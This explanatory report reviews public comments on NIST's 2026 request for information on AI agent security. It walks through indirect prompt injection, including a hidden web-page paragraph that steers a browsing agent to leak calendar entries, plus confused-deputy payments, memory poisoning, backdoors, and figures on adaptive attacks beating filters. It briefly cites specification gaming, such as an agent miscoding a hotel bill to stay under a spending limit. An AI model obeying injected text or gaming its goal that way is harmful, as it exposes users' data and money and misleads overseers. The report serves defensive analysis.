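# Public responses to NIST's 2026 request for information on AI agent security

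## What NIST asked about AI agent security and who replied

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how people can attack, protect, test and monitor AI agents. An AI agent combines at least one generative AI model with software and tools so that it can plan and take actions outside itself, such as sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. CIO Dive reported when the request appeared that many companies had already adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or planning for them, and had thereby opened new ways into their networks. Over the next two months NIST received replies from AI developers, security companies, banks, trade associations, think tanks, academics and a number of small outfits with their own frameworks.

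### NIST, CAISI and the request

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and works on measurement and technical standards. Its security guidance is voluntary for most organisations, though federal agencies have to follow parts of it. NIST does not license AI products and cannot fine the companies that make them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was behind the request. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. Its staff devise ways of assessing AI security, test models for weaknesses and work with industry on voluntary standards. They also have a commercial brief. The focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in a presentation that March included the secure deployment of American AI, spreading AI through the economy and tracking competition with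 China. In the January notice, NIST likewise described insecure agents as both a danger to public safety and an obstacle to adoption.

By October 2026 the centre had been renamed. NIST's current page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the agency used to write "AI". The probable cause is Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page that NASA updated in November 2026, cites that order as NASA's reason for revising its own wording. The subject matter stayed the same. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines "SI agents" by repeating much of the January definition of AI agents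 nearly word for word. The notice and the comments predate the change, so CAISI remains the natural name when discussing them.

The centre is small for the work it has taken on. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its legal status was also unsettled. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). These conditions affect how much use anyone will make of the comments.

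A request for information (RFI) is a formal notice in which a US agency asks for facts and views without proposing a rule. An agency that proposes a binding rule generally has to answer the significant objections it receives. An RFI binds nobody, and the agency doesn't have to answer or act on the responses. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST said only that responses "may inform" CAISI's evaluations, measurement methods and technical guidelines. NIST used slightly firmer wording in an announcement a few days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which said the input "will inform" future voluntary guidelines. CAISI has since started an AI Agent Standards Initiative.

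Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), two economists who summarized the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argue in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect. Courts can use a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, government buyers can write it into contracts, and insurers can ask about it before they sell a policy. Wallsten and Oh Lam offer this as a prediction and cite no cases, but it is plausible and would help explain why so many companies answered a notice that could not bind them.

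### How an agent works, and how an attack on one works

A user might ask an assistant that reads email and books travel to find a hotel near next month's conference, within the company's spending limit. Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools: search the mailbox, query a booking site, pay with the stored card. The model can only output text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. So the model outputs a mailbox search and receives the conference invitation, then outputs a hotel search with the right dates and receives a list of rooms. This continues until the model outputs a booking and a closing message to the user.

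Agents are vulnerable because the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as parts of one long input, and nothing in the format forces the model to treat only the request as an instruction. For example, an email might contain instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the model then outputs a call to the email tool with that address, the scaffolding sends the invoices. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*. Prompt injection is any input crafted to override a developer's or user's instructions, and it is indirect when the attacker puts the text in material the agent will read rather than interacting with the agent.

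A few other terms come up constantly in the comments.

*Least privilege* is the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The travel assistant needs to read the invitation but not to send mail to strangers. Withholding permission to send such mail makes the attack above fail even if the model tries to carry it out.

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. An agent that opens attachments in a sandbox can damage the sandbox's contents but little else.

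*Delegation* means passing authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. The traveller delegates the power to spend money to the assistant. If the assistant hands the flight search to a specialised agent, it may also pass on some of that power, which can make it hard to tell afterwards who authorised what.

### What the notice covered and what it left out

NIST published the notice on January 8, 2026 and accepted comments until 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on March 9. The notice defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The definition also covers systems in which further software coordinates several sub-agents. NIST added that such systems can run with little or no human oversight. It then narrowed its focus to agents that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes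 outside the agent system. The travel assistant qualifies because a paid booking remains after the program closes, but a chatbot that only answers questions about the travel policy does not.

Within that scope NIST set out three classes of risk:

- **Attacks through data.** An attacker feeds the model hostile material, either while a developer is training it (data poisoning) or while it is at work (indirect prompt injection).
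- **Planted backdoors.** Someone deliberately builds hidden behaviour into a model, which a particular trigger can set off later.
- **Harmful behaviour by uncompromised models.** Nobody has attacked anything, yet the agent still exposes, corrupts or blocks access to data. NIST's examples were models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that exhibit specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author did not want. An assistant that stays under the spending limit by filing the hotel bill as office supplies would be a mild case.

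These categories overlap. NIST's notice grouped data poisoning with the attacks through data, but its January 12 announcement used poisoning as an example of an insecure model, which is closer to the backdoors. Poisoning training data is also one way to plant a backdoor. The inclusion of uncompromised models matters more than this overlap, because it widened "security" beyond its usual sense of defence against an adversary and let commenters write about agents that cause harm through their own errors.

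NIST excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faults in login systems or in the handling of memory. It did not want general information on the security of generative AI, ordinary chatbots, or systems that look up documents to improve their answers but do not act on their own. It also ruled out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, a subject its draft guidelines already covered. Commenters could still raise an excluded topic if they tied it directly to the security of agent systems.

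CAISI's technical staff had already demonstrated agent hijacking, and the notice mentions defences then in use: least privilege, "zero trust" designs that check every request wherever it comes from, and training that ranks some instructions above others. It also lists existing NIST publications that might apply, including the AI Risk Management Framework and SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Much of the argument in the comments was about how far these publications apply to agents.

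The questions themselves came in five groups, with 24 lettered questions between them. NIST marked nine as priorities for anyone short of time.

| Group | Some of what NIST asked | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | What threatens agents but not ordinary software? How are the threats changing? Do they hold back adoption? What changes when several agents work together? | 1(a), 1(d) |
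| 2. Security practices | Which controls work on the model, on the system around it and through human oversight, and how mature are they? Which existing guidelines fit, and where do they fall short? | 2(a), 2(e) |
| 3. Assessment | How can developers find weaknesses before release and detect incidents after it? What should model developers tell the companies that build on their models? | 3(a), 3(b) |
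| 4. Deployment environments | How can operators limit what an agent reaches, undo what it did and watch for trouble? How should agents deal with outsiders, machines and other agents? | 4(a), 4(b), 4(d) |
| 5. Additional considerations | Where would government collaboration help most? Where should research go? What are other countries doing? | none |

The empty cell reflects NIST's priority, which was technical detail. NIST left questions about the role of government to commenters with time to spare, and many commenters answered them.

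NIST also asked for concrete examples and case studies, but it said it would post all relevant comments received by the deadline on a public website without redaction, and it warned people to leave out confidential business information. A company whose agent had leaked customer records would have had good reason not to describe the incident. Such a docket (the public file of a notice and its replies) is therefore likely to contain more recommendations than accounts of real failures.

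### Who replied

Wallsten and Oh Lam report "over 80 substantive comments" but do not explain what made a comment substantive. Their roundup names about 70 filers. The abstract of NIST's own summary contains no total. The docket numbers run past 500, but they identify filings and do not show how many comments NIST received or how many were substantive.

The list of names is incomplete too. It omits the Future of Life Institute (2026), a civil society group concerned with extreme risks from AI, and the joint comments of two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes as written from the perspective of companies implementing agents. It also omits the reply from the Computing Research Association, which has more than 270 member organisations. *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*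 (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026) is dated March 11, two days after the deadline, and NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions.

Most of the filers in the roundup are companies and their associations. Those that build models or agents include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Perplexity, Hugging Face, Cognition AI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The descriptions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions here are second-hand, from Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary. The Frontier Model Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). It draws on the expertise of its member firms, several of which also filed their own responses.

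Security companies such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk replied, as did digital identity and communications companies such as Okta and Twilio. Many business software makers also replied, including Salesforce, ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Autodesk. In banking, JPMorgan Chase sent a response, and the American Bankers Association filed jointly with the Bank Policy Institute's technology arm. Other replies came from the defence and government contractors Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen Hamilton, and from the consulting firms Boston Consulting Group and PwC. Many trade associations responded too, including groups representing telecoms, consumer electronics, software and small app developers.

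Fewer responses came from outside business. Researchers at Princeton, MIT, Johns Hopkins and the Wharton School filed comments. So did think tanks with differing outlooks, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours light regulation. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, also commented. Public and standards bodies that replied included the California Privacy Protection Agency, the Japanese national body on the international AI standards committee, and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites. Wallsten and Oh Lam name no trade union or consumer advocacy group, but they picked out only filings they found noteworthy, so some may still have replied.

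The filers also answered different questions. Twilio, Autodesk and PwC worked through all five groups of questions, Intel addressed only the last group, and the Japanese standards body wrote mainly about assessment. When twenty commenters recommend a control and the rest don't mention it, the rest may just have been writing about something else.

### How much weight the replies can bear

These people and organisations chose to respond, so they are not a representative sample of American companies. NIST addressed its notice particularly to developers, deployers and security researchers, and heard from those with the staff, motive and time to write. A trade association's filing may speak for hundreds of companies or repeat what its largest members submitted separately. Counting comments therefore shows which ideas are common among interested parties, but not how common they are among the businesses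 that use agents or the people whose email those agents read.

Many commenters also had something to promote. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. HAI.AI put forward JACS, its own system for signing messages between agents. The OpenID Foundation, which submitted *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), has developed identity standards for nearly two decades, and NIST's choice of an approach to agent identity could make those standards more or less important. The same was true of the smallest filers. The Box Commons, which builds credentialing infrastructure for agents, argues in *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) that a technically secure agent can still behave catastrophically and that NIST should recognise "behavioral safety" as a separate field. Piller (2026), in *Response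 to NIST Request for Information*, argues that perimeter-based access controls cannot secure agents that work across time and many services, and proposes a framework from Piller's own start-up instead.

Trade associations more often promote a policy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches" could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. NIST had not proposed any regulation, so the association was arguing against rules that someone might write later. That is a sensible use of an RFI from its point of view, but it gives little information about which controls work.

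Wallsten and Oh Lam are not very worried that one company will bend the guidance to suit itself. They argue that the filers work at many layers of the technology, and that no layer is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the whole. They worry more that NIST will adopt one design for agent identity, because every other company would have to build to it and the firm behind it would gain a lasting advantage. Only ACT, an association of app developers, raised competition directly, warning that guidance written with giant companies in mind could shut out small ones.

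The comments are still useful, since a company that sells identity software probably knows a good deal about how identity systems fail. But the commenters' interests make a bare recommendation less valuable, and a reader should ask whether it came with a test result, a documented incident, or at least a mechanism that someone else could check. Claims that are inconvenient for the commenter are also more credible. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum both argue that safeguards inside the model are not enough against prompt injection. That argument carries more weight from the Forum, which represents the developers of the models, than from CrowdStrike, which sells other safeguards.

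NIST published its own analysis of the replies in May 2026 as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that worries about security are a barrier to adoption. They also widely agreed that the basic principles and practices of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting to deal with agents satisfactorily. Commenters saw roles for government in giving guidance on implementation, helping organisations share information and promoting standards.

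In a separate review of the same filings, Wallsten and Oh Lam reached much the same view. The most common position they found was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new regime. The agreement between the two reviews is good evidence of what the filings contain, but weaker evidence about agent security itself, partly because NIST's questions encouraged these answers. NIST asked what threats were "unique" to agents, and stated in the notice that security problems could stymie adoption before asking to what extent they did. Security vendors have every reason to agree with both premises. However, the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't sell security products, also told NIST that the public and businesses would adopt agents more readily once the deeper security problems were dealt with.

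The finding about existing practice is the most useful of the three because it leaves open the practical question of how well that practice suits agents. Engineers devised least privilege and sandboxing decades ago for programs whose behaviour programmers had specified in advance, but an agent decides what to do next based on text that a stranger may have supplied.

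## Limits on agents that do not depend on the model's judgement

Several commenters told NIST that developers cannot rely on a model to refuse malicious instructions, so ordinary code must limit what the agent can do. Engineers call such a limit a *deterministic control*, because it gives the same result whatever the model outputs. For example, payment software that rejects any hotel bill above $300 will reject a $301 bill whether an attacker has manipulated the model, the model has made a mistake, or the hotel is worth the price. Such controls can therefore block legitimate actions, and research from 2026 suggests that this can be a serious drawback.

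Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and agents that browse the web, argued at length for limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly adapted version of the company's filing, starts from the old computing problem of keeping code apart from data.

### Why the model makes a poor guard

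Computers store code and data in the same memory, and many attacks work by making a machine run data as code. In an SQL injection, for instance, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command first and then inserts the visitor's text as data that the database never reads as a command.

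Language models have no such slot. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell commands from values. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates the two, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. According to Perplexity, an agent's prompt functions as code because it steers which tools run. Part of that prompt arrives while the agent is working, so nobody knows all of it until the run is over.

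Perplexity's example is a poisoned web page that makes a browsing agent read a user's Google Calendar and send the entries to an attacker. With some invented details, the attack might run like this:

1. A user who connected a calendar to the agent last month asks it to summarise the reviews of a restaurant.
2. The scaffolding fetches the restaurant's page and adds the text to the model's input. A hidden paragraph says that, to show correct opening times, an assistant must check the user's calendar and then load a certain web address with the entries attached.
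3. The model outputs a call to the calendar tool. The scaffolding runs it and adds the week's appointments to the input.
4. The model outputs a request to open the attacker's address, with the appointments written into the end of it. The browser opens the address, and the attacker's server records it.
5. The model outputs a summary of the reviews, and the user notices nothing.

The agent had permission to make all of these tool calls. A filter might have caught the hidden paragraph, and a better-trained model might have ignored it. But code could have stopped the leak without detecting an attack, for example by blocking access to the calendar while the agent reads outside web pages.

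Existing protections leave a gap because they assume that a person is using the computer. Perplexity notes that desktop systems give users wide access on the assumption that most people act in good faith, worry about consequences and work slowly. Browsers isolate websites from each other and rely on the user to judge when to move information between them. Agents now move much of that information, and they do it faster than a person could.

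Adding more agents can make this worse. Suppose a company's mail agent reads messages from suppliers but cannot spend money, while its finance agent can pay invoices but never reads outside mail. An attacker emails a false invoice with hidden instructions to have it paid. The mail agent passes on the request, and the finance agent pays because its developers set it up to act on the mail agent's requests. Security engineers call the finance agent a *confused deputy*, meaning a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Perplexity warns that such chains can bypass access rules that would have applied to a single agent doing the whole job, and that investigators then struggle to identify the component responsible.

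M3AAWG, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, whose members include internet and email providers, asked NIST for guidance on authenticating and encrypting messages between agents to reduce this problem. Those measures would stop an impostor from posing as the mail agent, but they would not stop the false invoice, because the mail agent really did send the request. The finance agent's software would also have to check whose authority the mail agent was acting on, which depends on credentials and delegation.

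### Filters and the arithmetic of false alarms

Perplexity recommends several layers of defence because it expects each to fail sometimes. The outermost layer deals with text before the model processes it. Some methods use small classifiers trained to spot injected instructions. Others leave the text in place and try to reduce its effect. *Spotlighting* marks outside text with special delimiters, and *sandwiching* repeats the user's request after that text. Perplexity describes this layer as an active research area with early use in products, and says it is not reliable protection by itself.

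The company's main objection to detection is statistical. Suppose an agent reads a million items, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless items. The filter catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 items, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a flagged item is really an attack is then

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

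or about one in a hundred. People who see the 99% and expect most alarms to be genuine commit the *base-rate fallacy*. For even half the alarms to be genuine, the filter could flag no more than 99 of the harmless items, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

Detectors in late 2026 were far from that rate. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom co-wrote Perplexity's filing, tested 16 models on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score among the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged 14–15% of the harmless pages. The team's own small detector wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.4%, depending on the page format. In the example above, even 1.35% would mean about 13,500 false alarms.

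In the same project, Chen and colleagues began with about 1.09 million distinct pages from real traffic that a deployed browser agent's classifier or keyword rules had flagged as suspicious over roughly a year. Three models then voted on each page, and only 5.3% were judged to be injections. This shows how much harmless material a warning system can flag, though it doesn't measure the classifier's own accuracy, because the pool includes crude keyword matches.

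How an agent responds to a suspected injection also matters, because an attacker who cannot hijack the agent may still be able to stop it from working. In tests reported in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), Meta's PromptGuard 2 filter discarded a tool's entire output whenever it flagged an injection there. An agent built on GPT-4o with this filter completed 60% of its tasks when nobody was attacking and 21% under attack.

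### Models trained to rank instructions

Developers also try to make the model itself more resistant. In an *instruction hierarchy*, the application labels each passage of input with a role, such as system, user or outside data, and developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked role when two instructions conflict. Perplexity says that this method, like input filters, is being actively researched and is in early use in products, but does not protect reliably on its own.

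The ranking is weak because the application combines all the passages and their labels into one sequence. The model has learned to follow the ranking, but nothing in its architecture enforces it. According to Perplexity, models also tend to weight recent text heavily, and training them to be helpful makes them more likely to comply with the latest request. The company says newer models follow the ranking better, but that most tests use conflicts with little relevance to security, such as whether to answer in capital letters. Some researchers have tried to build the roles into the model itself by giving each kind of text its own numerical representation.

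A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages containing injections and, in separate runs, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. This is evidence that better detection does not automatically make agents safer.

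### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, leaves a model little power if outside text manipulates it. The design uses two models. A *privileged* model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a simplified programming language. A *quarantined* model reads outside text, such as emails and web pages, but cannot call tools.

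If a user asks the agent to "Email Anna the address of the restaurant on this page," the privileged model writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts an address, and sends it to Anna. The quarantined model reads the page and fills in the address. Ordinary code runs the program, tags each value with its source, and checks the tags before any sensitive step. If the page contains a hidden instruction to read the calendar, the agent doesn't read it, because the program has no calendar step and the model that read the page has no calendar tool.

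Narisetty and colleagues summarise the results CaMeL's designers reported on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and workplace messaging. Under attack, an agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and no attack of the kind the design covers succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent needed about 2.8 times as much model input and 2.7 times as much output. The designers also showed that an attacker can sometimes infer private data, for instance by making the program halt with an error only in some cases.

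CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer. In the restaurant example, the page can still supply a false address, which Anna will receive. The designers explicitly say that CaMeL does not aim to prevent this kind of harm, in which poisoned text produces misleading text.

Perplexity presents CaMeL as an example of good system design and does not rate its maturity separately. The company says the approach is limited because someone has to define the legitimate sequences of actions in advance, which it calls an open challenge for agents that take novel and complex requests.

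### Hard limits in ordinary code

The last line of defence in Perplexity's filing is a set of simple rules, such as lists of permitted and forbidden tools, caps on how often an agent can delete files or move money, and checks that a tool call has the right form before the tool runs. The company rates these controls, together with requests for human confirmation, as the most mature layer because many agents in use already have them. The rating is based on how common the controls are, and the filing includes no tests of how well they work.

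A hard limit can't stop an attack that its rules permit. A list that permits both "read calendar" and "open web address" would have let the calendar data leak. Finer rules could forbid the combination, but Perplexity warns that detailed permissions require complex policies that are hard to write, check and maintain at scale.

Where an agent's security checks run also matters. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar systems. All four fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared model input. They also ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming material, so an attacker who compromises that code may be able to bypass the checks. Operating systems separated these functions long ago, and the paper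 concludes that well-understood techniques could fix many of the flaws, though some agent features remain insecure by design.

M3AAWG recommends applying least privilege to files, so that an agent can access only the folders its task needs. It also recommends that software check any system command an agent generates against a list of approved commands, and that the security rules be built into the core of the operating system or virtual machine, where the agent cannot easily reach them.

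### What the 90% figure measures

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time. An *adaptive* attacker studies how a defence responds and revises the attack, whereas a *static* test replays a fixed set of known attacks. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not name the study behind the number, but their description closely matches *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would benefit from effective defences.

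Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences and attacked each with whatever method seemed most likely to work. They used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based optimisation and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success close to zero. Some results on prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
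|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | – | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second run to expose injections | – | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The winning texts often looked harmless. One that passed the Protect AI filter was a company policy note requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file.

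The figure of "more than 90%" applies to most of the 12 defences, some of which, such as Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content and have little to do with hijacked agents. The attackers had ample computing power, and against the filters their search program had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually would not. The figure reflects what a determined attacker can achieve with repeated attempts, not the odds that a random malicious email will work.

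The study also did not test CaMeL or any similar design. All 12 defences it tested rely on prompting, training, filters or a hidden signal. The results therefore strongly support the claim that "the model will refuse" is not a control, but they are not direct evidence that deterministic limits work.

### Attacks on newer models and defences

Models have improved unevenly since then. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026) reported that indirect attacks succeeded at rates ranging from 66% against GPT-5.2 to 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, where each model ran in an agent built with its developer's own software kit. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark covering several model families, found that attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The two projects used different tasks and attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

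A low average success rate can also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they took injections, mostly from real websites, and had an attacking program rewrite each one up to 63 times in response to the agent's behaviour. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, but the rewritten ones succeeded on 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against five other models. The team did not run this test on the strongest models in its detection study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

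Better models may help attackers too. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) described a group of agents that share notes while they search for injections, and showed that the injections they find still work on frontier models. The most capable models were especially good at this coordinated searching.

Limits outside the model did better in adaptive tests. In *IterInject* (2026), a defence that restricted which tools the agent could use cut attack success on a DeepSeek model from 47.8% to 0.4%, while two defences that only changed the prompt left it at 15% and 19%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that had only six rounds to revise its attacks. The PIGuard filter stopped every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the revised attacks got through 28% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective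 defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion more than any other defence.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically to fool Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Task completion under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. The evidence is modest because they used one small model and one hand-written style of attack, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. Progent's check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the permissions and updates them as the task proceeds, so the limits still depend partly on a model's judgement.

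Limits on actions also fail to stop some attacks. Chen and colleagues distinguish attacks that change something, such as a file or setting, from those that only change what the agent tells the user. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the rewritten attacks succeeded 8% of the time when they had to change something and 41% of the time when they only had to corrupt the answer. A permission list does not prevent the agent from giving a false answer, which the user may then act on.

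### Virtual machines, containers and poisoned memory

Agents that write and run their own code need isolation as well as rules about tools. Developers commonly put each agent in a *container*, a type of sandbox that shares the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer.

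Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued to NIST for virtual machines, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) gives the company's reasoning. Coding agents run arbitrary commands and probe their surroundings in unpredictable ways, so an agent in a container may exploit a flaw in the kernel that all containers on the machine share. It could then reach the files, credentials and network connections of every other container. Cognition gives each session a small virtual machine instead of a container, and says that building this system took more than a year.

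The mechanism is sound and easy for others to check, but Cognition has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, because its post is meant to persuade companies to buy a cloud agent platform rather than build one. In another post that April, Cognition (2026) claims that there is "no path" from one session to another's files, which is a stronger guarantee than isolation can usually provide. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) points out that a useful virtual machine has to share resources with its host and provide some way to move files in and out.

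Isolation also does little to protect data that the agent needs for its work. If the browsing agent in the calendar attack had run in its own virtual machine, the appointments would still have left through the same web connection. The virtual machine would have protected the user's other files and other users' sessions.

M3AAWG asked NIST to consider *runtime memory poisoning* as well as poisoned training data. In this attack, someone plants false material in the databases, saved notes or current input that an agent uses as it works. The danger outlasts any single session. For example, an email might tell an agent to remember that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent saves the note. When the user asks it to pay the supplier three weeks later, the money goes to the attacker, although nothing in that day's input looks like an attack.

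A filter that examines only new material would miss this. Code that records the source of every saved note could help, since it could block a payment to a bank account that came from an unverified email. M3AAWG offers no documented case, but its members have dealt with the equivalent in spam filtering, where attackers corrupt the feedback that filters learn from. Perplexity adds that an agent can store a false fact with no attacker involved and use it in later decisions.

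NIST has since begun to update its vocabulary for such attacks. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. The draft focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. It has the same title as NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). NIST wants a common language for later standards and practice guides, and is taking comments on the draft until December 18, 2026.

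### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

The main objection to deterministic limits is that people want agents for jobs whose steps they cannot foresee. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy shoes. The shop requires a login and emails a one-time code, so the agent has to open the user's mailbox. A plan drawn up from the original request would not include that step, so strictly limiting the agent to the plan would block the purchase.

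Li, Wen and colleagues measured the effect. They noticed that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, which flatters any defence that makes the agent stick to its first plan. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning and contain useful instructions from third parties. These are the results for an agent built on GPT-4o:

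| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard filter | 10% | 2% |
| Tool restriction | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks on this model or the three others in the main comparison. The tool restriction is the same kind of defence that looked nearly perfect in *IterInject*. PIGuard did badly for a different reason, because it could not distinguish a shop's genuine login request from an attacker's instruction.

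The benchmark is deliberately difficult for defences that plan ahead. The researchers also told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL's designers rely on such confirmation when outside data has to trigger an important action. A real deployment might therefore score above zero, but it would interrupt the user more often. The attacks were static and fairly weak, so the low attack success rates in the last column may overstate how well the non-strict defences work.

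Agents are also most vulnerable when requests are open-ended. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. Static attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list" at some web address. They succeeded 64% and 43% of the time for the two more precise kinds of request. An injection on a to-do list can be just another item, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect.

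Hard limits therefore suit an agent that pays bills from known suppliers much better than they suit a general assistant. This is a problem for Perplexity, whose products are general assistants, and the company openly acknowledges it in its filing.

The Frontier Model Forum approached the issue from a wider list of dangers. It named four concerns:

- **Rogue action.** The agent does something harmful or against policy, often because of prompt injection, which the Forum calls "currently unsolved".
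- **Disclosure of sensitive data.** An agent that works across many tools and data sources opens new routes for leaks.
- **Integrity attacks.** An attacker poisons a model's training to plant a backdoor that ordinary input can later trigger.
- **Unsafe configuration.** Someone deploys an agent with weak authentication or uses it beyond what its designers intended.

Perplexity discusses many of the same topics, but the Forum gives more attention to how the customer configures the agent. Ordinary code can deal with bad configuration directly and contain many rogue actions and leaks. It helps less against a poisoned model that does damage through permitted actions.

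The Forum concludes that security will require "combining deterministic controls with dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". A reasoning-based defence might be another model that judges whether a proposed action fits the user's request. Perplexity would also keep model-based layers, but insists that at least one layer work without any model's reasoning. The Forum does not set that condition, and its member firms develop the models that would do the reasoning. The Forum's short filing includes no test of the combination.

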